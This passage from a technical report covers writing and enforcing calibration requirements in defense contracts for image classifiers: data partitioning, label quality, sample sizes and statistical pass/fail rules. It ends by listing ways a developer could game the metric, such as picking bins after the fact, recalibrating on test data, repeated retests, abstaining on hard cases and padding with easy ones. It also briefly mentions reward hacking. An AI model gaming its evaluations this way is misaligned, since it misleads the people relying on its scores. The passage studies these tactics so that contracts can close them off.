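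More recently, *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reported an ECE above 0.55 when networks trained on ImageNet photographs labelled sketches of the same kinds of objects. A correction designed for changed inputs often brought this below 0.15, which is still far above the tolerances used here. The remaining error also depended on the correction chosen, with three methods leaving 0.076, 0.084 and 0.162 when one network labelled cartoons. Sketches and cartoons differ from photographs more than images taken in most weather differ from those taken in clear air, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the errors to expect from a military camera.

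Cloud is a more realistic example. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) presents a network that labels each pixel of a scene from optical and radar images. It reports calibration separately for cloudy and cloud-free areas. Competing methods tended to be overconfident under cloud, while the new network stayed close to calibrated. The paper subtracts confidence from accuracy, so negative values mean overconfidence. The calibration gap uses the opposite sign convention, so a contract should state the order of subtraction.

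A separate correction for each condition can also increase other kinds of error. Taylor and colleagues set a detector's score threshold, without retraining the detector, so that it would miss at most 20 percent of objects. On one collection of driving images, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent at night when it used a threshold set on clear days. Separate thresholds for night images brought the misses back within the limit, but the detector then raised 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Taylor and colleagues measured misses, not calibration, but their result suggests that a limit for a difficult condition needs a second limit on false alarms, or the contractor may deliver an unusable system.

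### Who may see which data

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing distinguishes four kinds of data. Developers use training data to fit the model and validation data to choose its settings. Developers and testers share a test set, so that both evaluate the finished model in the same way. Testers also keep an independent test set, which developers do not receive and which shares no items with the other three sets.

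The independent set must represent operational use and draw on existing scenarios, such as those for defense planning. It must allow for spurious or erroneous inputs and combine the kinds of data the model was trained on with out-of-distribution samples, which are new examples from outside that range. The program manager and the test organizations appoint a trusted agent to help build and maintain the test data, and the test organizations hold the independent set in reserve.

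These rules govern operational and live fire testing, so the contract has to repeat them for the acceptance test. Calibration also requires a fifth set that the manual does not list.

| Data | Who has it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Contractor | Fitting the model |
| Validation | Contractor | Choosing the model's settings |
| Recalibration | Contractor | Adjusting the finished model's scores |
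| Shared test | Contractor and government | Comparing versions during development |
| Independent test | Government only | Deciding whether to accept the product |

The recalibration data must be separate from both the training data and the acceptance data. Carrell and colleagues found that networks look almost perfectly calibrated on their training examples, so recalibration on those examples would correct almost nothing. A correction fitted to the acceptance images would remove the measured calibration gap on those images whether or not it worked on others. The recalibration data should also come from the required conditions, with the stated class mix or with weights that restore it.

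Requiring that the training set and the independent set share no items is too weak for video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different items but almost the same picture. If one is in the training set and the other is in the independent set, the test measures what the model has memorized. The contract should therefore separate the sets by whole recordings, and where possible by individual vehicle, site and day.

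The government needs test images from at least one site and season that the contractor's data do not cover. The guidebook describes the common practice of setting aside 10 to 30 percent of the training collection for testing, and advises checking that the parts are statistically similar. Such a test cannot show whether the classifier works at a new site, because it uses more images of the same kind. The government should report results on the new images separately from results on the familiar ones, because a pooled result would depend on the proportion of each. The manual suggests checking how much the finished test set differs from the training data and how closely it matches the operational environment.

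The manual allows synthetic images in the independent set, which can help with conditions that are dangerous or expensive to stage. But a simulated truck may be easier to recognize than a real one, which would make the classifier look less overconfident than it is. The guidebook advises comparing the statistics of synthetic and real data and watching for differences in performance. The tester can also measure the calibration gap on real and synthetic images of the same conditions. If the gaps differ, the tester should report the synthetic results but not use them to decide acceptance.

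The manual also states that the independent set should grow over time and that requirements and test plans should define that growth. For a contract, the set should be fixed and given a version number before each acceptance test, and should grow only between tests. Otherwise the two sides could dispute which images the limit covers.

### Labels that are good enough to test against

Calibration tests are sensitive to labeling errors in the test images. Suppose a classifier reports a mean confidence of 0.95 and is right 95 percent of the time. If 3 percent of the test labels are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the classifier's own, almost all of them will make a right answer look wrong. Measured accuracy falls to about 0.92, and the classifier appears overconfident by about 0.03. That is more than half of a 0.05 tolerance, and the contractor would have good reason to dispute the result.

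The best way to label test images accurately is to record each object's identity as the images are taken. On a test range, the government knows where it parked each vehicle, and position trackers can follow the moving ones. If the images come from real operations, people have to label them afterwards, and they may disagree when the target is small or blurred.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes between hard labels, which give each image a single class, and soft labels, which record the distribution of annotators' answers. The choice between them can decide whether a classifier passes a calibration test. Suppose that for each of 100 blurred images, seven of ten analysts answer "truck" and three answer "van", and the classifier reports "truck, 0.70". The classifier is perfectly calibrated against the soft labels. If the tester instead treats the majority answer as the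 truth, all 100 predictions count as correct and the classifier appears underconfident by 0.30. Neither result shows how many of the objects were trucks. A contract for a system that identifies vehicles should therefore use the object's recorded identity where it exists. Where it doesn't, the contract should state how many analysts label each image and how disagreements are handled, and it should require analysts to label the images without seeing the classifier's output.

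Discarding the disputed images is a poor solution. They are mostly the difficult ones, so removing them raises accuracy and hides overconfidence in the cases where a reliable score would help most.

### Frames from the same track

A video camera can produce 10,000 labeled frames in a few minutes, but they carry much less information than 10,000 separate images. If the classifier mistakes a truck for a tank in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the number of independent images that would be equally informative:

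effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of frames and *m* is the number of frames in each track, which is a series of frames that follow one object. The correlation *ρ* measures how alike the results are within a track, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. For 10,000 frames in tracks of 30 with a correlation of 0.5, the result is 10,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 645.

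Longer tracks add little information because, at this correlation, a track is never worth more than 1 / 0.5 = 2 independent images, however many frames it has. The tester can therefore label fewer frames from each track. If the tester keeps only three frames from each of the 333 tracks, the remaining 1,000 or so frames are worth about 500 independent images, even if the correlation stays at 0.5. The government would save 90 percent of the labeling work and lose less than a quarter of the information.

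The tracks may also be correlated with each other. If all 333 show the same four trucks on the same afternoon, the test provides little evidence about other trucks or other days. The contract should therefore set minimum numbers of tracks, individual vehicles, sites and days in each cell, along with the number of detections. The tester can estimate the correlation from an early trial, before the two sides agree on the size of the final test.

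### Rare events and representative data

A test set that represents the mission exactly may contain almost none of the cases that matter most. If one object in 500 is a missile launcher and there is fog 2 percent of the time, a representative set of 100,000 objects would include about four launchers in fog. Such a set can be counterproductive, because its size makes the test look thorough, and a contractor who wants a better overall result will work on the common cases.

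The guidebook calls for test data that are statistically representative of the events in the mission. It also calls for separate measurements of average and worst-case performance, because the average often describes a machine learning system poorly. These demands conflict because a single sample with events in their natural proportions rarely serves both purposes.

The solution is to collect far more of the rare cases than the mission would supply and to correct for this in the calculation. The tester gives each case a weight:

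weight = share in the mission / share in the test set

The following figures are made up for illustration and describe a test with extra images from night and fog. The shares refer to detections in the confidence band that operators act on.

| Condition | Share in the mission | Share in the test set | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 40% | +0.01 |
| Clear night | 18% | 30% | +0.04 |
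| Fog | 2% | 30% | +0.12 |

The overall gap is 0.052 without weights, which corresponds to no real mission, and 0.018 with them, which is what a unit would experience on average. Neither figure shows the gap of 0.12 in fog, so the government needs the result for each cell as well as the weighted one.

Adding images of a rare class, such as launchers, takes more care than adding images of a rare condition, because it changes the class mix and therefore the calibration gap within a cell. The tester has to apply class weights before calculating each cell's gap. In the earlier example with equal numbers of military trucks and other objects, each truck would get a weight of 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1 and each other object 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. The 90 trucks and 10 other objects scored at 0.90 then count as 9 and 19, which gives the same accuracy of 0.32 as before.

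After weighting, each of those 10 other objects counts 19 times as much as a truck. If chance had produced 13 of them instead of 10, the estimated accuracy would have been 0.27. When targets are rare, a precise test therefore needs many images of ordinary objects that resemble targets, such as civilian trucks, as well as extra images of targets.

The program office must choose the extra cases by class and recorded condition before it sees the classifier's results. The guidebook recommends adversarial searches to find a model's worst failures, and these searches help find new conditions to test. But a tester cannot use the images from such a search to calculate a calibration gap, because the search selected them for being misclassified, and no weight can correct for that.

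The wording below is made up for illustration.

> The Government will calculate the calibration gap for each required cell, with detections weighted to the class mix stated in the schedule. The Government will also report one overall gap, weighted by each cell's stated share of the mission. The overall gap is for information and shall not offset a failure in any cell.

If the government keeps the score and true identity of every object in the test, it can recalculate the results when a unit moves to a region with more fog or fewer targets. It needs a new test only if the new region has conditions that the original test did not cover or vehicles that look different.

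## How many samples are needed and how to decide pass or fail

A test on a limited number of images measures calibration only approximately, even if the images represent the mission well. The contract therefore has to state how many images the government will use and how the pass or fail rule allows for chance. Comparing ECE with a limit is a poor rule because chance alone pushes ECE upward.

### Why a perfectly calibrated classifier can fail

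Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier labels 1,000 images, all with scores close to 0.90, and the tester sorts them by score into ten bins of 100. The true calibration gap in every bin is zero. But the number of correct labels in a bin varies by chance, just as 100 coin tosses seldom give exactly 50 heads. The standard deviation of a bin's accuracy, which measures this variation, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

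ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so a bin that comes out 0.03 too high does not cancel one that comes out 0.03 too low. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the average distance from the center is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The expected ECE is therefore

0.80 × 0.03 ≈ 0.024

Under a limit of 0.02, this classifier would fail about three times in four. With the same 1,000 images, the expected ECE rises to 0.034 with 20 bins and falls to 0.017 with five, so the number of bins could decide whether the classifier passes. Halving the expected ECE takes four times as many images. The government would need about 23,000 images to reduce it to 0.005 with ten bins.

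The bias almost disappears when a classifier is badly calibrated. If the scores exceed accuracy by 0.05 in every bin, the expected ECE is about 0.051. Measured ECE therefore tends to understate the difference between a perfectly calibrated product and a poorly calibrated one.

The signed calibration gap in a single cell has no such bias, because chance errors above and below the true value average out over many tests. This is another reason to set limits cell by cell. But the signed gap still varies from test to test, so it also needs a decision rule that allows for chance.

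### Better estimates of ECE

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) measured the bias under realistic conditions. They took the outputs of ten image networks, fitted smooth curves to the distribution of scores and to the accuracy at each score, and generated artificial test sets from those curves. They could then calculate the true error from the curves and compare it with the measured error. The bias grew as the true error shrank. Equal-count bins again gave less bias than equal-width ones.

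Roelofs and colleagues also compared two corrected estimates. Debiased ECE, which comes from research on weather and climate forecasts, subtracts the part of each bin's gap expected from chance. The sweep method, which they proposed, keeps adding equal-count bins until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next, on the theory that a drop is probably noise. On the realistic data, the sweep method's average bias was about 31 percent smaller than that of debiased ECE, but debiased ECE did better for perfectly calibrated classifiers. A developer choosing among three recalibration methods would have picked the best one for seven of the ten networks using the sweep method, but for only three using ordinary ECE.

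ECE can also be too low, because opposite gaps in the same bin cancel out. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, prove a limit on the combined error from binning and chance for two-class problems. With *N* images in *B* bins of equal width, the average distance between the measured ECE and the true error is at most

(1 + *L*) / *B* + √(2*B* ln 2 / *N*)

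where *L* is the fastest rate at which true accuracy can change with the score (1 for a perfectly calibrated classifier). More bins reduce the first term and increase the second, so the best number of bins grows with the cube root of *N*. For 1,000 images and *L* = 1, it is about 23, but the guarantee is then only 0.27. Actual errors are usually far smaller, so a contract cannot sensibly use this formula as a safety margin.

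A newer estimate avoids bins. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the test data into five parts, trains a recalibration method on four of them, and uses it to judge whether each score in the fifth is too high or too low. This is repeated until each part has been the fifth once. The estimate is the average of score minus outcome where the score seems too high, and outcome minus score where it seems too low, with an outcome of 1 or 0. If the directions are all correct, the average matches the true error apart from chance. Each wrong direction lowers the average.

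The researchers tested this on real classifiers' scores with artificial labels, so they knew the true error. On 168 classifiers with three or more classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimates. On 176 two-class classifiers, its default version was statistically tied with ordinary ECE in equal-count bins when both measured the average absolute gap. Most methods that used the same cases to fit and measure the error gave estimates that were too high in 69 to 98 percent of these two-class tests, compared with only 13 to 34 percent for V-ECE and its variants.

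V-ECE tends to be too low, so a buyer who relies on it could accept a product that should fail. In two-class problems it typically recovered 84 percent of the true average gap, so a product with a true gap of 0.057 might show 0.048 and meet a limit of 0.05. V-ECE is better suited to justifying a rejection, because a contractor can hardly blame upward bias when the estimate exceeds the limit. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimate exists even in the simplest setting. The contract therefore needs a rule that explicitly accounts for uncertainty in the estimate.

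### Three rules for the same measurement

Any rule based on a sample creates two risks. The buyer's risk is the chance of accepting a product whose true gap is as large as the tolerance or larger. The seller's risk is the chance that the government rejects a well-calibrated product. Suppose a cell has a tolerance of 0.05 for overconfidence. The contract could let the product pass if:

- the measured gap is below 0.05;
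- the test finds no significant overconfidence, meaning that the gap is no larger than 95 percent of the gaps a perfectly calibrated product would show by chance; or
- the upper 95 percent confidence bound is below 0.05. This bound is the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the measured gap.

The table gives the chance of passing under each rule, assuming an accuracy of 0.90, independent images and a normal approximation.

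| Images in the cell | True gap | Measured gap below 0.05 | No significant gap | Upper bound below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 88% | 95% | 32% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 50% | 68% | 5% |
| 223 | 0 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 223 | 0.05 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | over 99% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 50% | under 1% | 5% |

If the contract bases acceptance only on the measured gap, a product whose true gap equals the tolerance has an even chance of passing, however many images the government collects. A larger test does make products well beyond the tolerance less likely to pass.

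If the only requirement is that the test find no significant gap, a contractor with a doubtful product has a reason to argue for a small test. With 50 images, a product whose true gap equals the tolerance passes 68 percent of the time. But with 1,000 images, a product with a true gap of 0.02, well within the tolerance, would fail about two times in three.

Under the upper-bound rule, a product fails unless the test shows that it meets the requirement. The buyer's risk stays at 5 percent for any sample size, and a small test mainly hurts the seller, since only 32 percent of perfect products would pass with 50 images. A contractor with a good product therefore has a reason to support a large test. The upper-bound rule is usually the right one for an acceptance decision, provided the contract fixes the sample size before anyone sees the results.

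### What tests of perfect calibration involve

Research on calibration mostly uses tests of the "no significant gap" kind. The simplest is a resampling test, which works with ECE or any other calibration measure:

1. Calculate the measure from the classifier's scores and the true labels.
2. Keep the scores but replace each true label with a random one, drawn according to the classifier's own probabilities. An image scored 0.90 for "tank" becomes a tank with probability 0.90.
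3. Calculate the measure again with the random labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of the random results that exceed the real one. If it is below 5 percent, reject the hypothesis that the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

The random labels show what a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same scores would produce, including the upward bias. In the first example of this section, the random values of ECE would center on 0.024 and about 5 percent would exceed 0.033, so a measured ECE of 0.03 would not be evidence of a fault. Small tests can still detect large errors. In the earlier example with 30 predictions in three classes and a class-wise error of 0.179, only about 1.6 percent of random results were higher, so the test rejects perfect calibration.

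With ECE, the result of this test still depends on the choice of bins. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, address this by testing many bin widths. For a two-class problem, or for confidence scores marked right or wrong, their method works as follows:

1. Divide the range of scores into two equal bins.
2. For each image, calculate *d*, the outcome (1 or 0) minus the score.
3. In each bin with *n* images, calculate (mean of *d*)² − (sum of *d*²) / *n*². The second term removes the part of the squared gap that chance would be expected to produce.
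4. Add up the results, weighting each bin by its share of the images.
5. Compare the total with a critical value, which the tester finds by simulating a perfectly calibrated classifier.
6. Repeat with 4, 8, 16 and more bins, and reject perfect calibration if any total is too high. Each comparison uses only a fraction of the 5 percent false alarm rate, so that the whole procedure stays within it.

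Suppose a bin holds 100 images scored 0.90. If 80 labels are right, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is 0.0017, which leaves 0.0083. If 90 are right, the squared gap is zero and the correction is 0.0009, which leaves −0.0009. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the results average to zero over many tests.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to recalibrated image networks and found that a lower ECE did not always mean a better test result. On 8,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, the test rejected a network with an ECE of 0.0062 but not another with an ECE of 0.0113. They also prove that if the calibration gap can switch between positive and negative arbitrarily fast as the score changes, no test with a finite sample can reliably detect even an average error of 0.1. A test therefore has to assume that the gap changes fairly smoothly with the score.

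They stress that failing to reject perfect calibration does not prove it, but suggest that users may treat the classifier as calibrated until contrary evidence appears. That may be reasonable for a researcher, but a government that has to accept or reject a product on a fixed date would be giving the contractor the benefit of the doubt. These tests are more useful during development, when they can show whether recalibration made a real difference.

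### What a confidence interval adds

A buyer needs to know how large the calibration error could be, which a yes-or-no test of perfect calibration doesn't show. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) provides a confidence interval for squared-error ECE, which averages the squared gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

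The method starts with a corrected estimate similar to T-Cal's. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, does not work because the estimate varies much less for a perfectly calibrated classifier than for a miscalibrated one. It could also include negative values, which are impossible for a squared error. The new interval accounts for both problems and includes zero only if the estimate is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration. Taking the square root of each end puts the interval on the same scale as the scores.

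In simulations with only 100 cases, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Bootstrap intervals, a common alternative built by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data, contained it too rarely when the true error was small. For a real model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated error was 0.045. The bootstrap interval ran from 0.030 to 0.113, which suggests miscalibration, while the new interval ran from 0 to 0.083, which does not rule out perfect calibration.

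This model would pass a "no significant gap" rule because the new interval includes zero. It would fail a rule that sets a tolerance of 0.05 on the upper bound, because the data do not rule out an error of 0.08. Only the second rule protects a buyer from accepting a model whose error could be that large.

Sun and colleagues' interval can also support a limit on ordinary ECE. The square root of the average squared gap is never smaller than the average absolute gap, so an upper bound on the first also bounds the second. The guarantee holds only approximately in finite samples and assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with the score. The interval covers error averaged over all scores, so it cannot replace limits on individual cells. For one cell, the simpler upper bound on the signed gap is enough.

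### How many images one cell needs

The sample size for one cell follows from the two risks. To pass, the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors must be below the tolerance. A perfectly calibrated product will show a gap of more than 0.84 standard errors in 20 percent of tests. If the government wants 80 percent power, meaning that such a product passes 80 percent of the time, the tolerance has to equal 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.485 standard errors. With accuracy *p*, this gives

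*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) × 2.485² / (tolerance − true gap)²

For an accuracy of 0.90, a tolerance of 0.05 and a true gap of zero, the test requires about 223 images. Tightening the tolerance to 0.02 raises this to about 1,390.

| Tolerance | Images if the true gap is 0 | Images if the true gap is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 223 | 348 |
| 0.03 | 620 | 1,390 |
| 0.02 | 1,390 | 5,560 |

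The right-hand column is more realistic, since no product is perfect. With a tolerance of 0.02, a true gap of only 0.01 quadruples the number of images needed. A contractor who reduces the gap well below the tolerance can therefore save the government a great deal of testing, or greatly improve the chance of passing a test of fixed size.

Suppose a product reports a mean confidence of 0.90 on 223 images. If 198 labels are right, the measured gap is 0.012 and the upper bound is 0.047, so the product passes. If 195 are right, the measured gap is 0.026, only about half the tolerance, but the upper bound is 0.062, so the product fails. Bidders need to understand before they sign that a product can fail even when its measured gap is within the tolerance.

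Several assumptions affect these numbers:

- They count only images that fall in the cell. If 5 percent of a test's detections have the required label, conditions and confidence band, 223 detections in the cell require about 4,460 in total.
- They cover overconfidence only. If the contract also limits underconfidence to 0.05, with a 5 percent risk on each side, the cell needs about 309 images. The illustrative clause in the first section uses a 95 percent interval, which leaves only 2.5 percent on each side and requires about 379.
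- They assume independent images, so a test that uses several frames from the same track needs more.
- The normal approximation fails when errors are rare. At an accuracy of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.05, the formula gives 25 images, on which a perfect product would usually make no errors at all. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors, requires 78 images with at most one error.

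Weighting the samples also makes the estimate less certain. In the earlier example with 90 trucks and 10 other objects, weighting the images to match the mission's class mix reduced the estimated accuracy to 0.32. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.07, compared with less than 0.05 for 100 unweighted images with the same accuracy. The tester should therefore calculate the bound from the weighted data.

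These sample sizes are small compared with those in research on whole classifiers. Roelofs and colleagues found that detecting a calibration error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 samples, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 0.10 could be detected reliably. They simulated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, where outcomes vary more on average than they do near 0.90, and they tested for errors across the whole range. Testing whether one cell is overconfident takes less data, but the result applies only to that cell.

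### How many images 60 cells need

Suppose the contract has 60 cells and the product must pass in all of them. With 223 independent images per cell, a perfectly calibrated product has an 80 percent chance of passing each one. Its chance of passing all 60 is 0.80^60, or less than two in a million. On average, it would fail 12 cells.

For a 90 percent chance of passing all 60, the chance in each cell must be the 60th root of 0.90, which is 0.9982. A perfect product exceeds a gap of 2.92 standard errors with the remaining probability of 0.0018, so 2.92 replaces 0.84 in the formula:

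*n* = 0.09 × (1.645 + 2.92)² / 0.05² ≈ 750

The government then needs 750 images per cell, or 45,000 in total. If the product's true gap is 0.02 in every cell, the total rises to about 125,000.

Under this rule, testing more cells does not increase the buyer's risk, so the government does not need a stricter confidence level. A product at or beyond the tolerance in even one cell has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that cell, and therefore at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

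If the government rejects a product whenever any of 60 separate tests finds a significant gap at the 5 percent level, a perfectly calibrated product fails about 95 percent of the time. To avoid this, the tester would have to use a much stricter level for each test, as T-Cal does for its different bin widths. Matsubara and colleagues define test-based calibration error as the percentage of scores that fail a statistical test, and they deliberately don't correct for the number of tests. If each test uses the 5 percent level, this metric would average about 5 percent even if every score were correct, so a contract limit of 3 percent would be unreasonable.

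### Dividing the risk between buyer and seller

Lowering either side's risk requires more images. For one cell with a tolerance of 0.05, a buyer's risk of 5 percent and a seller's risk of 20 percent require 223 images. Raising the buyer's risk to 10 percent reduces that number to about 163. Keeping the buyer's risk at 5 percent and lowering the seller's risk to 5 percent increases it to about 390.

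The buyer's risk should depend on the harm a false score could do. For a cell in which operators fire without further review, the government may want a buyer's risk of 1 percent. For a cell that only determines the order in which analysts review images, 10 percent may be enough. The seller's risk also affects the government, because bidders who fear that a good product will fail by chance may raise their prices or decline to bid.

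Each retest increases the buyer's risk. If a product stays exactly at the tolerance, it has a 5 percent chance of passing one test, almost 10 percent of passing at least one of two, and about 23 percent of passing at least one of five. A contractor may believe that recalibration fixed the fault when it changed nothing. The contract should therefore limit the number of tests and divide the total buyer's risk among them, for example 2.5 percent for each of two tests.

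### Reducing the number of images

The simplest way to reduce the number of images needed is to define fewer cells. The nine combinations of camera, light and range in the previous section need about 550 images each, or about 5,000 in total, for one label and confidence band. Using fewer cells also reduces the number of images needed per cell, because the system has fewer chances to fail. But merging cells can hide opposite errors, so the program office should merge cells only if they lead to the same decision and early trials suggest they have similar calibration gaps.

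The contract could also allow a few failures. With 390 images per cell, a perfect product has a 95 percent chance of passing each cell and a 92 percent chance of passing at least 55 of the 60. This reduces the total to 23,400 images, but the government could have to accept a product that is badly overconfident in up to five cells. The option is therefore suitable only for less important cells, with a separate requirement that the product pass all the critical ones.

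Pooling keeps the cells separate but uses the results from related cells to improve each estimate. Suppose the true gaps in a group of cells have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and one cell has 100 images, which gives a standard error of 0.03. A standard statistical model gives the cell's own result a weight of

0.02² / (0.02² + 0.03²) = 0.31

and the group mean the other 0.69. If the cell's measured gap is 0.045, the pooled estimate is 0.021 and its upper bound is 0.048, so the cell passes a tolerance of 0.05. On its own images, the upper bound would be 0.094.

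The saving in samples depends on the assumption that this cell resembles the others. If the group covers trucks in clear weather and the cell covers trucks in fog, pooling could hide the error the cell was meant to reveal. The two sides would need to agree on the groups and the model before the test, and the critical cells should still pass on their own data.

Sequential testing has no such drawback. The tester examines the images in batches and stops when the result is clear. The tester cannot apply the usual bound after each batch, because every check gives a bad product another chance to pass. With two equal batches, the buyer's risk of accepting a bad product rises from 5 percent to about 8 percent, and with five it rises to about 13 percent. For two batches, setting the bound at 1.875 standard errors instead of 1.645 at both checks brings the risk back to 5 percent.

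For the 60 cells, the government could plan on 410 images per cell and a second batch of 410 for any cell that does not pass on the first. A perfect product would pass about 93 percent of its cells on the first batch and would have at least a 90 percent chance of passing all 60. On average, the test would use about 26,000 images instead of 45,000, with a maximum of 49,200. If the government has to record all the images during a single trial, most of the saving would be in labeling.

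The tester can also stop early when a product is clearly failing, which does not increase the buyer's risk. The contract should fix the batch sizes and limits in advance, assign images to batches at random, and prohibit software changes between batches. If the contractor changes the classifier after seeing the first results, the government has to restart the test with new images.

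## How a developer could meet the number without reporting useful confidence

When acceptance or payment depends on one number, developers make choices that improve that number, often without bad faith. An engineer who bins the results three ways and reports the lowest error may sincerely believe it is the best estimate. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing describes a similar problem in training, called reward hacking, in which a model improves the quantity it is trained on without serving the mission. Its human example is an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work and returned forms. The guidebook recommends testing early for this weakness. A program office can test a draft clause the same way, by looking for the easiest change that would make a failing product pass.

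### Choosing the bins after seeing the results

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) calculates the calibration error of one model under five binning rules. The error is 0.133 with five equal-width bins, 0.143 with ten and 0.156 with 20. If a contract limited the error to 0.14 without specifying the bins, the contractor could pass by choosing five. The choice of bins mattered less for comparing two recalibrated versions of the model, which ranked in the same order under every rule.

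The problem is worse when scores cluster on a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examines a language model whose confidence scores are mostly round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100 percent, so a small shift in a bin edge moves many cases into a different bin. The model's ECE differed by up to about 13 percent depending on whether it was calculated with 10 or 20 bins.

Wide bins tend to favor the contractor because opposite errors in the same bin offset each other. In an example from *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026), forecasts with a true error of 0.127 look almost perfect when the bins are too wide. With 5,000 test cases, a tester could use up to 303 bins before chance made the error too hard to detect. Kipnis works with forecasts of continuous quantities, so the 303-bin limit does not apply to classifiers.

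The remedy is a scoring script, frozen by both sides before the test, that takes the score log and the true identities and returns a pass or a fail. It fixes the bin edges, the cutoff for low scores and the treatment of ties and missing records. They can check the script on a made-up log with a known answer and record a digital fingerprint of the file so that any later change is visible.

### Fitting the scores to the acceptance data

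*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that calculating ECE amounts to fitting a recalibration method to the test data. A contractor who obtains each bin's accuracy can use it as the new score for every image in that bin, which reduces the ECE on the same images to zero.

The harm depends on how much independent evidence the images provide. Suppose a cell has 223 independent images and an accuracy of 0.90, and the contractor subtracts the measured gap from every score, which brings the measured gap to zero. The remaining true gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 and exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 less than 1 percent of the time. If the 223 images are instead frames from a few tracks and provide only as much evidence as 20 independent images, the measured gap is still zero, but the standard deviation is 0.067 and the true gap exceeds the tolerance almost one time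 in four.

A contractor could do this almost as well with images of the same vehicles at the same range on the same day as with the acceptance images themselves. Both sides may obtain such images innocently if they use the same test range. The contract should therefore withhold the test data and also require the contractor to list the sites, dates and vehicles in its recalibration data. The contractor should also deliver the finished software, including the recalibration settings, before the government opens the test set.

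### Retesting on the same images

Each retest gives a failing product another chance to pass by luck. That chance is smaller when the retest uses the same images rather than new ones, because successive versions of a classifier make many of the same errors.

Feedback helps the contractor much more. If the government reports a gap of +0.08 in a cell of 223 images, the contractor can subtract 0.08 from every score in that cell and be certain of passing there on the same images. The guidebook warns that a model can do well on test cases by chance, because the cases are few compared with the possible inputs. Repeated tests on the same set let a contractor search for a version that does well by chance.

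The contract should therefore require new data for each retest and let the contractor submit only one version at a time. The government can give the used images to the contractor for recalibration, so the money spent on them isn't wasted. If a second collection is too expensive, the government can divide the first by site and day before the first test and keep part of it sealed. Each part must be large enough for a full test.

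### Abstaining on hard cases

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles "military truck", each with a score of 0.95. It is right about 760 of the 800 vehicles in the open and 130 of the 200 that are partly hidden. Overall accuracy is 0.89, so the gap between score and accuracy is +0.06. If the classifier abstains on all the hidden vehicles, accuracy on the rest is 0.95 and the gap disappears, but operators get no help with the vehicles that are hardest to identify.

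Abstention can also be useful, since withholding a score may be better than reporting a false one. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, train a second network to decide when a classifier's confidence is too unreliable to report. This reduced calibration error by 18 to 25 percent compared with simpler rules, such as abstaining whenever confidence is low, when averaged over different shares of answered cases. They also prove that for any classifier and any required share of answered cases, some rule for abstaining leaves the calibration error no higher than before. A contractor can therefore always look for such a rule, and the contract has to limit the share of cases the rule may leave unanswered.

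Fisch and colleagues suggest setting a minimum share of cases that the classifier must answer, such as 80 percent. In the truck example, an 80 percent minimum would let the classifier skip every hidden vehicle. Even a 90 percent minimum would let it skip half of them. That would reduce the gap to 0.033 and its upper confidence bound to 0.048, just inside a tolerance of 0.05. If the 90 percent minimum also applied separately to hidden vehicles, the classifier could skip only 20 of them, the gap would be about 0.055, and the product would fail.

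The minimum has to cover all the vehicles in a condition, because the tester cannot assign an unscored case to a confidence band. The wording and limits below are made up for illustration.

> In each required operating condition, the system shall report a label and a confidence score for at least 90 percent of the vehicles present, and for at least 90 percent of partly hidden vehicles. A label without a confidence score does not count as a report.

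A contractor could meet this clause but avoid the check on scores of 0.90 and above by giving doubtful vehicles a score of 0.89. The contract should therefore also require a minimum share of real trucks to be labeled "military truck" with a score of at least 0.90. This minimum share should not be too high, because a calibrated score for a hidden truck may well be below 0.90.

### Adding easy cases

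In the earlier example of a detector with too few cases in its action band, the ECE over 10,000 detections was 0.0195. Adding 10,000 test images on which the detector has no calibration error would halve the ECE to about 0.0098. The detector would then meet a limit of 0.01, but operators would still act on the same 125 wrong labels. This can happen without anyone planning it, because clear pictures of parked vehicles are the cheapest to collect.

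Separate limits for each cell do not fully solve the problem. In that example, the action band held 500 detections with a score of 0.95, and 375 were right, a gap of +0.20. Suppose the tester adds 1,500 close, clear views, and the detector labels them all correctly with the same score. Accuracy in the band rises to 1,875 out of 2,000, or about 0.94, and the gap falls to about 0.01.

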